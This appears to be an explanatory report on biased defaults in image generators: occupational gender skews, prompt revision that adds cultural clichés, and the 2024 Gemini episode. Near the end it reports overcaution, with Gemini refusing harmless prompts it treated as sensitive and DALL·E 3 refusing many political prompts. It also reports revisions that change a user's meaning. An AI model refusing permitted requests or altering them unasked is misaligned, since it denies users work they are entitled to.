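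In the US, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but the model generated mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the model ties whiteness to prestige as well as exaggerating existing imbalances.

The exact percentages warrant some caution. The researchers chose several of the ten jobs because of their known imbalances, and the method forces every face into one of three racial groups. CLIP, which classified the faces, is also a component of Stable Diffusion, so it may share the image generator's associations.

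Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, in *Stable Bias* (2023), covered 146 professions and three systems. They didn't want to label gender or ethnicity directly, because a generated figure has neither, so they worked by comparison:

1. They generated 2,040 pictures from 68 prompts that combined terms for gender and ethnicity, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work".
2. Software sorted these pictures into 24 clusters by appearance.
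3. They generated pictures for each profession without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and assigned each one to a cluster.

Forty percent of the profession pictures fell into one cluster, whose typical prompts described white men or left gender and ethnicity open. The table groups the jobs by the share of their US workers who are women, and shows how many pictures fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

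| Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to the real share of women in the jobs most segregated by gender but showed too few women in the balanced ones. DALL·E 2 showed few women except in jobs that women dominate. The clusters are an indirect measure, but a separate count of the words "woman" and "man" in automatic captions gave almost the same averages: 38, 33 and 20 percent women for the three systems, compared with 47 percent in the workforce.

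The two studies describe slightly different problems. Bianchi and colleagues found that the images exaggerated stereotypes in both directions, so jobs held mostly by women appeared even more female-dominated. In the study covering a wider range of jobs, women were mainly underrepresented.

### Job prompts on newer models

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) prompted four generations of Stable Diffusion for images of people in 20 jobs. For each job, they used five neutral phrasings and generated 20 images per phrasing with each model, for a total of 8,000 images. A classifier labelled the apparent gender of each figure, and its labels matched one researcher's on 48 of 50 sampled images. On average across the 20 jobs, women make up about half of US workers.

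| Model | Men in the images | Shortfall of women against the US workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points |

SDXL performed worst of the four models, and its successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, performed best. Much of the improvement came in jobs that mostly women do, where the share of men fell from 65.5 percent in SDXL to 45.2 percent in the newer model. Among pilots, however, the share of men rose to 98 percent, from between 80 and 88 percent in the earlier models.

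Gupta and Brown also report that newer models respond more strongly to small changes in wording, but the evidence for this is weak. Across the five phrasings, the share of men had a standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. With 20 images per phrasing, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when men and women are equally likely.

These four models date from 2022 to 2024, and there is much less evidence on job prompts for later products. Gupta and Brown made 100 images with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, released in 2025, for the five jobs where the open models were most skewed. A little over two thirds showed men, compared with 84.5 percent for the open models. The test used one phrasing and 20 images per job, so it only weakly suggests that the product is less skewed.

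In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran a larger test on two recent products, using prompts that named no job, such as "a person, photorealistic" and "someone, photorealistic". More than 96 percent of the people in the 3,200 images from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 looked white. Gemini mostly produced women and GPT mostly men, so a male default isn't an inevitable result of training on web images. These results don't show how either product draws "a doctor", because the job brings its own associations.

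### How much of the skew does the model add?

Reporting bias can make a model seem to exaggerate its training data, as in the earlier example of the bananas. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether this happens with gender. They compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with photographs from LAION, on which both models were trained, for 62 occupations. Their measure of *bias amplification* is

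A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

G is the percentage of women in the generated images, and T is the percentage of women in the training photographs. A positive value means the output is further from an even split than the training data.

For doctors, T was 40.8 percent. The results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 500 images generated per prompt, were:

| Prompt | Women | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of the face of a doctor" | 33.7% | 7.1 points |
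| "A portrait photo of a doctor" | 3.8% | 37.0 points |
| "A photo of a doctor smiling" | 14.6% | 26.2 points |
| "A photo of a doctor at work" | 57.6% | none, as the majority changes |

The claim that the model draws doctors as men therefore holds for three of these four prompts. The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation. An audit that used only the portrait prompt would show almost no women, while one that used only "at work" would show slightly more women than men.

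Averaged over all the prompts and occupations, apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points. But the prompts never mention gender, while 59.5 percent of the training captions do, and captions tend to mention it when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68 percent of the captions for photographs of women state the person's gender, compared with 30 percent for men. Since 17.6 percent of the mechanics in the photographs are women, 1,000 such photographs would divide roughly like this:

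| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 176 | 824 |
| Caption states the gender | 120 | 247 |
| Caption doesn't state it | 56 | 577 |

Women appear in about 9 percent of the photographs whose captions don't mention gender, half their share of the whole set. Those captions most resemble the prompt "A photo of the face of a mechanic", for which the model generated women 1.6 percent of the time. The amplification is 16 points when measured against all the photographs, but about 7 when measured against those with similar captions.

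Seshadri and colleagues made this kind of correction across the occupations, and also looked for captions whose wording was close to the prompts.

| Training photographs used for comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompt | 6.76 points |
| Both conditions | 4.35 points |

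Matching the captions removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Wording matters partly because one word can cover different jobs. The people called "president" in LAION include the heads of companies and basketball clubs, but when prompted with "a president", the model generated national leaders, often American ones.

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions state the gender and the model drew what they said. For captions that didn't state the gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Large errors in opposite directions can also average out to near zero. "A photo of a mechanic at work" produced 35.3 percent women, twice their share in the photographs, while the other three mechanic prompts produced almost none.

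The paradox changes the explanation for the bias, but someone who asks for a mechanic's face still gets a man more than 98 times in 100. If captions are a large part of the cause, developers can address it, and Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like the prompts people type. They tested only two early models and English text, and nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison for products whose training data is secret.

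### What share would be right?

To call an output skewed, we need a *reference distribution*, the spread of attribute values to compare it with. For the prompt "A photo of the face of a mechanic", 1.6 percent of the images showed women, and how skewed that is depends heavily on the reference distribution chosen. All the figures below are for this prompt. The workforce figure comes from Gupta and Brown, and the rest come from Seshadri and colleagues or the estimate above.

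| Reference | Women | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 4% | 2 points |
| Training photographs with similar captions | about 9% | 7 points |
| All training photographs | 17.6% | 16 points |
| Equal shares | 50% | 48 points |

The *actual workforce* is the best standard when a picture serves as information. If 22 percent of US surgeons are women, pictures in that proportion don't mislead anyone about who performs operations. But a model that follows this standard will reproduce existing inequality, including any that discrimination caused. The standard also does little for people who make only a few pictures, since a set of four surgeons drawn at that rate will include no women 37 percent of the time.

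Official job categories don't always fit the prompt either. US statistics count janitors (about 29 percent women) separately from housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). Gupta and Brown used 46 percent for "cleaner" but warned against relying on it. Their "scientist" figure of 48 percent likewise averages over physicists (about 20 percent women) and psychologists (about 75 percent).

*Equal shares* avoid these problems and give each group the same visibility, which suits uses such as a careers leaflet. But they sacrifice accuracy, because half of the mechanics shown would be women, about twelve times the US share. Someone also has to decide which groups to include. Most audits use two gender categories, and there is no agreed list of ethnicities. Pushing for variety can also produce factual errors in historical images, as Google found with Gemini in 2024.

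One argument for basing defaults on the user's own country is that a user in Germany might reasonably expect "a doctor" to look like the doctors there. *BAFIS* (2026) compared image models with German employment statistics, and *The Digital Mirror* (2025) also looked at regional job figures in its study of DALL·E 3 and Ideogram. However, a system may not know where the user is, and the picture may be for an audience elsewhere. The language of the prompt is a poor substitute for location. In *BAFIS*, German prompts reduced the gender skew in most job categories but worsened the ethnic skew.

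Training data is the right reference for tracing the source of a skew but a weak one for judging whether the skew is acceptable, because the captioned photographs that happened to be on the web don't establish how doctors should look. The mechanic example also shows that the training data doesn't provide a single figure for comparison.

The choice of benchmark can change how models rank. Of the four models Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is clearly the best when measured against the US workforce. But it does no better than the oldest model when the benchmark is equal shares. Its average distance from an even split is 29.1 points, compared with 28.9 for the oldest.

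Findings deserve the most weight when they hold whether the images are compared with the actual workforce or with an equal split between men and women. Women made up 1 to 18 percent of the scientists the four models drew, below even their share of physicists in the workforce. They made up 8 to 20 percent of the cleaners, below even their share of janitors. These results can't be defended as either realistic or fair.

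### Is every unrequested attribute a hallucination?

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose a definition that would not require a reference. "Hallucination" usually means content that a model adds without support from its input. They define *attribute hallucination* in images as any attribute that the prompt neither states nor implies. Their examples include a doctor who is always a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always white, tall and tiered. Most tests of image models check only whether the requested things appear, and Kasaei and Rohban also want to test for what the model added.

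The objection to this definition of hallucination is that an image model has to give a doctor some age and clothes, just as it has to give a dog some breed. Read literally, the definition covers any detail the prompt left out, so a woman in a green coat is as much a hallucination as a man in a white one. Nearly every picture would fail, and the test couldn't distinguish a model that draws only men from one that draws a variety of people.

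The idea works better for objects, which Kasaei and Rohban treat separately. A model can draw "a bowl of apples" without adding oranges, so any orange it adds is avoidable.

The paper's examples suggest a repair, since they describe what a model "consistently" or "always" draws, and researchers can count such patterns across images. But they would still need a reference distribution to compare the counts with, even if they adopt the new term. The paper is a short position statement without experiments, and it doesn't measure how often any model draws the male doctor or the white cake.

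### How people experience the defaults

Image counts are also a poor measure of how much extra work a default creates for the person using the system. In *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), de Groote and Riccio watched ten artists work with Stable Diffusion 3, with a limit of ten images each. The study shows how much work such problems create, but not how common they are, because the artists chose subjects they expected the model to get wrong.

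One artist asked for "a female AI research expert" and kept getting a polished white woman who seemed to be posing for an advertisement. Instructions such as "No white person" and "No glasses" failed, which is consistent with larger tests in which models handled negation poorly. Adding "Japanese" changed the woman but also made the bright office dark, which the artist interpreted as a stereotype about overwork.

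Another artist wanted an image of a tired café owner at the end of a long shift. When the prompt specified that she was blonde, she often smiled and posed anyway, but the Gambian and Latin American versions looked serious and busy. De Groote and Riccio call these *secondary biases*, because correcting one stereotype introduces another. There were few images, and each new prompt also produced an entirely new picture, so any single change could be due to chance.

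An audit of outputs misses some of the harm because it can't detect images that people decided not to make. One artist considered depicting a religious figure but chose a safer subject for fear that the model would produce a caricature. A few defaults were pleasant surprises, such as when an artist found that the default café owner was a woman.

Evidence from the people depicted is scarcer. *Pixels of Prejudice* cites a 2024 study by Ghosh and colleagues in which exoticised AI images of India negatively affected Indians' perceptions. For the wider effects of repetition, Bianchi and colleagues rely on older psychology research that links repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, with discrimination and hostility. One study found that Black students did worse in exams under the pressure of stereotypes about their performance. This research makes harm from generated images plausible,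 but it doesn't measure whether repeatedly generating doctors as men affects people's career choices.

### Four tests for a harmful default

A reasonable way to separate harmless defaults from harmful ones is to ask four things about each:

- **Social group:** does the attribute mark people as belonging to a group, such as a gender or an ethnicity?
- **Fact:** would someone who took the images as typical believe something false?
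- **Accumulation:** does the effect grow as the same choice recurs across many images?
- **Control:** can the user notice the default and change it?

A default that neither singles out a group nor misleads anyone does little harm, however often it appears. If a default does either, repetition increases the harm, though giving users control over the default limits it.

| Default | Social group | Fact | Accumulation | Control |
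|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever for "a dog" | No | Hardly misleading | Little effect | Easy |
| White tiered cake for "a wedding cake" | Indirectly, through custom | Misleading in some places | Some effect | Usually easy |
| Man for "a doctor" | Yes | Depends on the share and the country | Strong effect | Easy to change, hard to notice |
| Cows on pasture for "a dairy farm" | No | Very misleading in the US | Strong effect | Hard |

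Drawing a golden retriever when a prompt just says "dog" is a harmless default. Viewers know that other breeds exist, and the earlier tests found that models generally draw the breed a user names. Always defaulting to retrievers is dull and may annoy some users, but it doesn't affect anyone's social standing.

The *wedding cake* is a milder cultural default. Bianchi and colleagues found that 99 percent of Stable Diffusion's front doors looked more like its North American doors than its Asian or African ones, and defaulting to a white tiered cake similarly presents one custom as the norm. A couple planning a different kind of wedding will notice at once and can describe the cake they want. The default does more harm in a stock-image library or a children's book about weddings around the world, where readers may not know what is missing.

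The *male doctor* meets the description of a harmful default when men appear far more often than any defensible share, as they did with the portrait prompt. The gender is easy to change, since Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew it correctly 98 percent of the time when a training caption stated one. The default is harder to notice, because a single male doctor looks normal and most users never see the other 499. Even people comparing sets of images did badly in the Google DeepMind pilot when nobody told them which attribute to watch. Users who don't notice the default won't type "a female doctor", and the burden of asking falls mostly on the people it leaves out.

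A default can be harmful even when the image doesn't depict a person. In *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025) asked DALL·E 3 for "A dairy farm" 100 times and got cows on pasture every time. Fewer than 3 percent of lactating dairy cows in the US have access to pasture, compared with 99 percent in New Zealand, so the default is accurate for New Zealand but badly wrong for the US. Naming the country in the prompt hardly helped, as 90 to 100 percent of the images still showed pastoral scenes.

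Many people who ask for a dairy farm may want only a pleasant illustration, so Sheng and colleagues also asked for an image that "accurately represents the reality" of most dairy farms. The cows were still on pasture in 94 percent of the results. A user who has never been inside a dairy barn would have no way to tell that such an image is inaccurate, even after asking for accuracy.

The setting also affects how viewers judge the animals. Faunalytics' *Foreground And Background* describes an experiment in which people rated photographs of pigs edited into different surroundings, and the surroundings strongly influenced the ratings. Grass behind a cow can therefore suggest that the cow is well treated. In DALL·E 3, most of that grass came from prompt revision rather than from the image model.

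## How prompt revision adds details the user did not write

In prompt revision, a language model may translate the user's prompt, correct its spelling, or add objects and scenery, such as the grass in DALL·E 3's images of dairy farms. The image model then generates an image from the revised prompt. Companies can also use revision to vary the people in their images, which became controversial with Gemini in 2024.

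### Why some image models need long prompts

*Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues, 2023) explains why OpenAI built this step into DALL·E 3. Web captions usually name the main subject and omit details such as the sink in a kitchen, the position of objects, and ordinary colours and sizes. The researchers trained a captioning model to describe these details at length, and its descriptions made up 95 percent of DALL·E 3's training captions. In smaller trials, models trained on long captions produced images that matched detailed descriptions much better than those from models trained on the original captions.

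Long captions should also weaken the reporting bias that may explain the round cookies. But image models work best with text that resembles their training captions, so a model trained on long descriptions is less suited to a short prompt like "a man holding a sword".

OpenAI had GPT-4 expand the prompt to between 15 and 80 words. The instructions included an example in which "a man holding a sword" became a pale figure with long white hair, standing in a dark forest with a glowing blue blade. Another example started with a frog playing dominoes and added a jacket, jeans and an elderly raccoon as the opponent. The examples given to GPT-4 therefore included invented details as well as clarifications of what the user meant.

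Betker and colleagues tested the effect on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. They used a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images to check whether each picture matched the original short prompt.

| Model | Correct with short prompts | Correct with expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL·E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| SDXL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL·E 3 gained 10.6 points, compared with about 4 for the other models. This fits the idea that training on long captions makes a model depend more on long prompts, although DALL·E 3 differed from the other models in many other ways. The main drawback of revision is that it can add objects the user didn't request, and the test doesn't measure this because the judge had instructions to disregard objects that the prompt didn't mention.

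If the image model receives only the revised text, the distribution of images for the user's prompt is

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(revised prompt | prompt) × p(image | revised prompt)

where the sum covers every revision the language model might write. Suppose an image model draws a golden retriever 40 percent of the time when the text just says "dog". The language model writes "golden retriever" into 80 percent of its revisions and leaves the breed open in the rest. If the image model always draws the breed it is given, 88 percent of the pictures will show retrievers (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4). Retraining the image model until its own share falls to 10 percent would lower the total only to 82 percent.

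### Where the revised text appears

Most users never see the revised prompt. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) report in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* that companies that disclose revised prompts do so through their APIs, the interfaces that developers' software uses, and not on their websites.

OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation says the main language model automatically revises prompts when it calls the image tool, and the reply includes the new text in a `revised_prompt` field. In the documentation's example, the request is for a tabby cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which leaves unclear which animal has the scarf. The revision puts it on the otter and makes both animals "cute and friendly", which the user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *Images* reference page, which covers calling an image model directly, lists the same field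 as optional.

Google gave developers more control over prompt revision in its Imagen models. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a setting that turns revision off, but warns that doing so may reduce image quality and make the image match the prompt less closely. The API returned the revised prompt only if the original had fewer than 30 words, but developers could also read and edit a revision in Google's cloud console.

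Revisions of the same prompt can vary in their wording and still repeat the same defaults. In the documentation's example, the prompt is for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, in the style of Van Gogh. The reply contains two revisions, one with a tuxedo and one with a dark suit, but both add a white shirt, a bow tie and a background of blue, green and yellow.

Google has since moved developers to its Gemini image models. The *Nano Banana image generation* guide for these models describes a "thinking" process that reasons through complex prompts and produces interim images before the final one. If that process also fills in missing details, researchers may have no separate revised prompt to examine. xAI still revised prompts but stopped returning the revised text around March 2026, so Urman and colleagues could not include its system in their audit.

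### WORLDVIEW: 280 everyday prompts in 31 settings

That audit uses WORLDVIEW, a benchmark that tests what the revision step does when a prompt names a place. It starts with 280 English prompts for everyday subjects, such as "a living room", spread evenly over 14 areas of life, including housing, work, politics and celebrations. To avoid building in one country's assumptions, researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts.

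Each of the 280 prompts has a baseline version in English that names no place. It also has 31 versions that name a place and use a language spoken there, such as the Italian for "a living room in Italy". Some places appear in several languages, such as Switzerland in German, French and Italian. With 32 versions of each prompt, there are 8,960 in total.

Urman and colleagues gave them to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. DALL·E 3 refused many political prompts, including 72 percent of those about mainland China, so its results cover fewer subjects for some places. The paper prints some randomly selected revisions:

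| System | Original prompt (in English) | Some of the added details |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | "a couple" | A man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | "a lawyer in Finland" | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif |
| DALL·E 3 | "an opposition politician in Australia" | The Sydney Opera House and a koala |
| DALL·E 3 | "a person doing sports in Egypt" | The Nile and the pyramids |

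### How far a place is from the default

Linguists call a category *unmarked* when people treat it as normal and don't need to point it out. "Nurse" is unmarked for many speakers who would say "male nurse" for a man. The first score in the audit, *contextual markedness*, applies this idea to places by measuring how much a revised prompt changes when the original names one:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(baseline revision), e(revision for the place))

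Here e is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. Two revisions with the same meaning score close to 0, and the score rises as their meanings diverge.

The US had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the UK at 0.24 to 0.35. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high. The length of the revised prompts explained almost none of the variation.

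A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Chicago. The comparison also mixes place with language, since the baseline is in English and most of the other prompts aren't. Language may explain part of Finland's high score, but it can't explain why the US scored lower than the UK, Australia and India, since all four were prompted in English.

Even the US score is hard to interpret on its own, because the same prompt can produce different revisions, as the raccoon example shows. Repeating the baseline would probably also give a score above 0. The ranking is more informative than the exact numbers, though the rankings agreed only moderately across the three systems.

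### When the same few details appear everywhere

A revision can differ greatly from the baseline and still suit the subject, for example by adding local dishes to a prompt about dinner. The second score, *cultural flattening*, looks for a small set of local details that turns up whatever the subject is. It uses the words that revision added, after software removed the names of countries, cities and landmarks. A word counts as distinctive if revision adds it often for one place and rarely for others. The score then averages two shares:

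flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

*Prevalence* is the share of the vocabulary added for a place that is distinctive, counting each word once. The cut-off for "distinctive" is set separately for each system. *Spread* is the share of prompts whose revisions add at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 18 percent of the added vocabulary is distinctive and 238 of the 280 revisions add at least one of the top ten words, prevalence is 0.18, spread is 0.85 and flattening is about 0.52.

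Swiss and Nordic settings scored highest. All three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system, and Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. The US, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

Urman and colleagues regard flattening as a combination of high prevalence and high spread, but the average of the two can be high when only one is. The example above scores higher than a place with 0.50 on each measure. Swiss and Nordic settings were uneven in this way, with prevalence of only 15 to 22 percent and spread of 77 to 96 percent, so spread is the clearer finding. In at least three quarters of these revisions, the language model added one of the same ten words, even though the prompts ranged from family life to advertising and policing.

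The three systems also chose many of the same words. The table lists words that appear in the top ten for all three.

| Place and language | Words that all three systems favoured |
|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | snow, winter, pine, forest, Nordic, Scandinavian |
| Switzerland, German | alps, alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, desert |
| Saudi Arabia, Arabic | desert, palm, thobe, abaya, Islamic |
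| UK, English | union, jack, decker, telephone |
| US, English | suburban |

The British list evidently refers to the Union Jack, double-decker buses and telephone boxes. The American list has only one word, which fits the finding that the US is closest to the default.

Any of the ten words counts toward the 96 percent spread, including regional labels such as "Nordic", which the software didn't remove. A revision that describes an office as Scandinavian counts as much as one that puts a snowdrift outside the window, so the spread doesn't mean that 96 percent of the revisions mention snow.

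Many of these details are also common in the places themselves. Finland gets snow, and many Saudi men wear a thobe, a long robe. Judging whether these details appear too often requires a reference distribution, as it does for doctors, and the study deliberately doesn't offer one. Urman and colleagues argue that the people who live in a place should help decide what good representation looks like. Some cases are fairly clear without an exact figure; for example, few Australian politicians appear in public with a koala.

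### Does the revised text change the picture?

Stereotyped text matters only if it affects the image. In the three commercial systems, prompts with more marked revisions also tended to produce more marked pictures, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.50. But the image models might have drawn pyramids for Egypt anyway. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test:

1. They took original prompts in English about the US, the UK, Australia and India, along with GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of them.
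2. They gave both versions to a fast version of SDXL and to Flux 2, open models with no revision step of their own, and kept all other settings the same.
3. A vision-language model described every image, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

Because each image model drew both versions, its own biases were present on both sides of the comparison.

| Place | Markedness, SDXL | Markedness, Flux 2 | Change in flattening, SDXL | Change in flattening, Flux 2 |
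|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.691 → 0.707 | 0.583 → 0.660 | +22.5% | +9.2% |
| India | 0.775 → 0.780 | 0.692 → 0.743 | +3.6% | +2.0% |
| UK | 0.647 → 0.708 | 0.588 → 0.698 | +33.7% | +51.5% |
| US | 0.601 → 0.647 | 0.529 → 0.627 | +6.6% | +1.2% |

The markedness figures are medians for the original and revised prompts. All the increases were statistically significant except India's in SDXL. Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in Flux 2, but the UK accounted for about four fifths of the rise in Flux 2. Some individual scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. The scores in this test seem to be sums of prevalence and spread rather than averages, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones, though the percentage changes still are.

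Any added detail can make a picture less like the baseline, whether or not the detail is cultural, so the rise in markedness is weaker evidence of stereotyping than it looks. In Flux 2, the typical increase was largest for the US, even though revision added the least distinctive vocabulary there.

The words in the image descriptions are more convincing. The table shows how often some of them appeared.

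| Image model | Place | Word | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 | UK | union | 11.7% | 40.1% |
| SDXL | UK | union | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| Flux 2 | Australia | desert | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| SDXL | Australia | desert | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Flux 2 | US | suburban | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Flux 2 | India | kurta | 7.8% | 16.7% |

Because the subject, image model and settings stayed the same, the extra flags and deserts came from the revised text. Some additions were purely decorative, such as the sunsets that became more common in SDXL's pictures of Australia and the US.

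India is a partial exception because the image models already had strong associations with it. Flux 2 produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and revision added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns made with coloured powder). In SDXL, revision also reduced the share of descriptions containing "unpaved" from 6.7 percent to zero. So revision sometimes replaces one stereotype with another, and turning it off would still leave the image model's own stereotypes.

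### How far the causal result extends

The main causal test used only English prompts and covered only four places, none of them among the Swiss and Nordic settings with the highest flattening scores. A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of language from that of revision. The researchers compared images from unrevised German, French and Italian prompts, from unrevised English prompts that named Switzerland, and from revisions of those English prompts. The revisions added lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly affected unrelated things such as billboards. This supports the main test, but the researchers didn't exclude images in which the model had misunderstood the non-English prompt.

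Both tests depend on a vision-language model to describe the pictures, and it may detect a Union Jack more reliably than an ordinary British kitchen. Urman and colleagues checked 150 descriptions by hand and found no invented cultural details, but they call this check informal.

The choice of language model may matter more. To save money, the researchers used a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, to revise the prompts for GPT-Image-1.5, and a larger one might add fewer clichés. They also tested the effect of the revised text only in SDXL and Flux 2, so the results don't show how much it contributes to GPT-Image-1.5's output.

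OpenAI and Google have since announced end dates for all three audited systems. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API in May 2026, Notebookcheck reported. Google planned to shut down Imagen as early as August, according to its *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. OpenAI set December 1 as the last day for GPT-Image-1.5. The similar word lists from two companies suggest the problem isn't specific to one product, but they don't show how the replacements behave.

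### Cultural defaults without revision

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) examined cultural defaults in five open image models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-schnell and Qwen-Image. Its short prompts followed fixed templates, such as "Modern house in Kenya, photorealistic". They covered 36 subjects in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the US, and another set of prompts named no country.

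The researchers grouped each model's images by appearance and compared how each country's images were distributed across the groups. Averaged over the five models, images for prompts with no country were closest to those for the US, with a similarity of 0.892 out of 1. China and Korea were almost as close, at 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria scored 0.864. In all five models, images for the US and for prompts with no country also looked modern rather than traditional.

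The US's margin over China and Korea is too small to mean much, and the study covered only six countries, so another country might have matched the default more closely. But the sample pictures of a bride and groom, a chef and a farmer look nearly the same whether the prompt names the US or no country. A prompt for "a farmer" would therefore probably still produce an American-looking one without the revision step.

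## Gemini in 2024 and other changes to how people are shown by default

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and seemed to refuse to draw white people. Google had been trying to show a range of people when a prompt didn't specify ethnicity, which OpenAI had also been trying to do since 2022.

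### OpenAI's changes to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that describe a person without stating race or gender, such as "firefighter", so that its images would more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

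OpenAI didn't publish the percentages behind that ratio. If it means 12 times as likely, the share of people who noticed variety was at most about 8 percent before the change and could have been anywhere from a few percent to nearly 100 afterwards. The ratio measures only whether people noticed variety, so it doesn't show that the images reflected the world's population more closely.

The announcement described the technique as working "at the system level" and gave no further details. A 2022 press report archived by the AI Incident Database describes DALL·E 2 pictures containing words that users hadn't typed. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the reporter that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless it is in the prompt. The stray words suggest that OpenAI was adding terms to users' prompts.

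OpenAI was more open about the next version, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in images from an early trial were mostly white, young and female. ChatGPT revised users' prompts before DALL·E 3 drew them, so OpenAI responded by tuning ChatGPT to describe more diverse people when a prompt lacked such details.

The company compared several versions of this step by scoring how closely their revisions matched the behaviour it wanted. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

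| Second rewrite | Score with original instructions | Score with tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No second rewrite | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with the tuned instructions but without a second rewrite, partly because another rewrite would have slowed image generation. That version scored only 3 points above the untuned one and 13 points below the best.

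The system card also gives examples of revision going too far. In a scene about "tiny potato kings", ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles. In another example, adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed the scenery behind him as well as his ethnicity. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic changes could alter a prompt's meaning and go against what a user wanted. It published the card in October 2023, four months before the Gemini episode.

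The card doesn't include the instructions, but users soon extracted them. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, quotes a rule to use "all possible different DESCENTS with EQUAL probability". The rule's examples were Caucasian, Hispanic, Black, Middle-Eastern, South Asian and White. "Caucasian" and "White" usually mean the same thing, so drawing evenly from that list would make a third of the people shown white and none East Asian.

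The rule seems to have been short-lived. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites an account by Vincent Conitzer and Derek Leben, who found the rule in instructions that Leben had extracted in December 2023 and reported that it was gone the following month.

### What went wrong with Gemini

Google launched Gemini's image feature, which used the model Imagen 2, at the start of February 2024. Its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and its apparent refusal to draw white people, outraged many people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google paused Gemini's images of people on 22 February, while critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

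The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), he identified two faults:

- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't allow for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range.
- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

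Raghavan said that a request for football players or someone walking a dog should usually produce a range of people, but that a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. He said Gemini's images should also fit any cultural or historical setting the prompt specifies.

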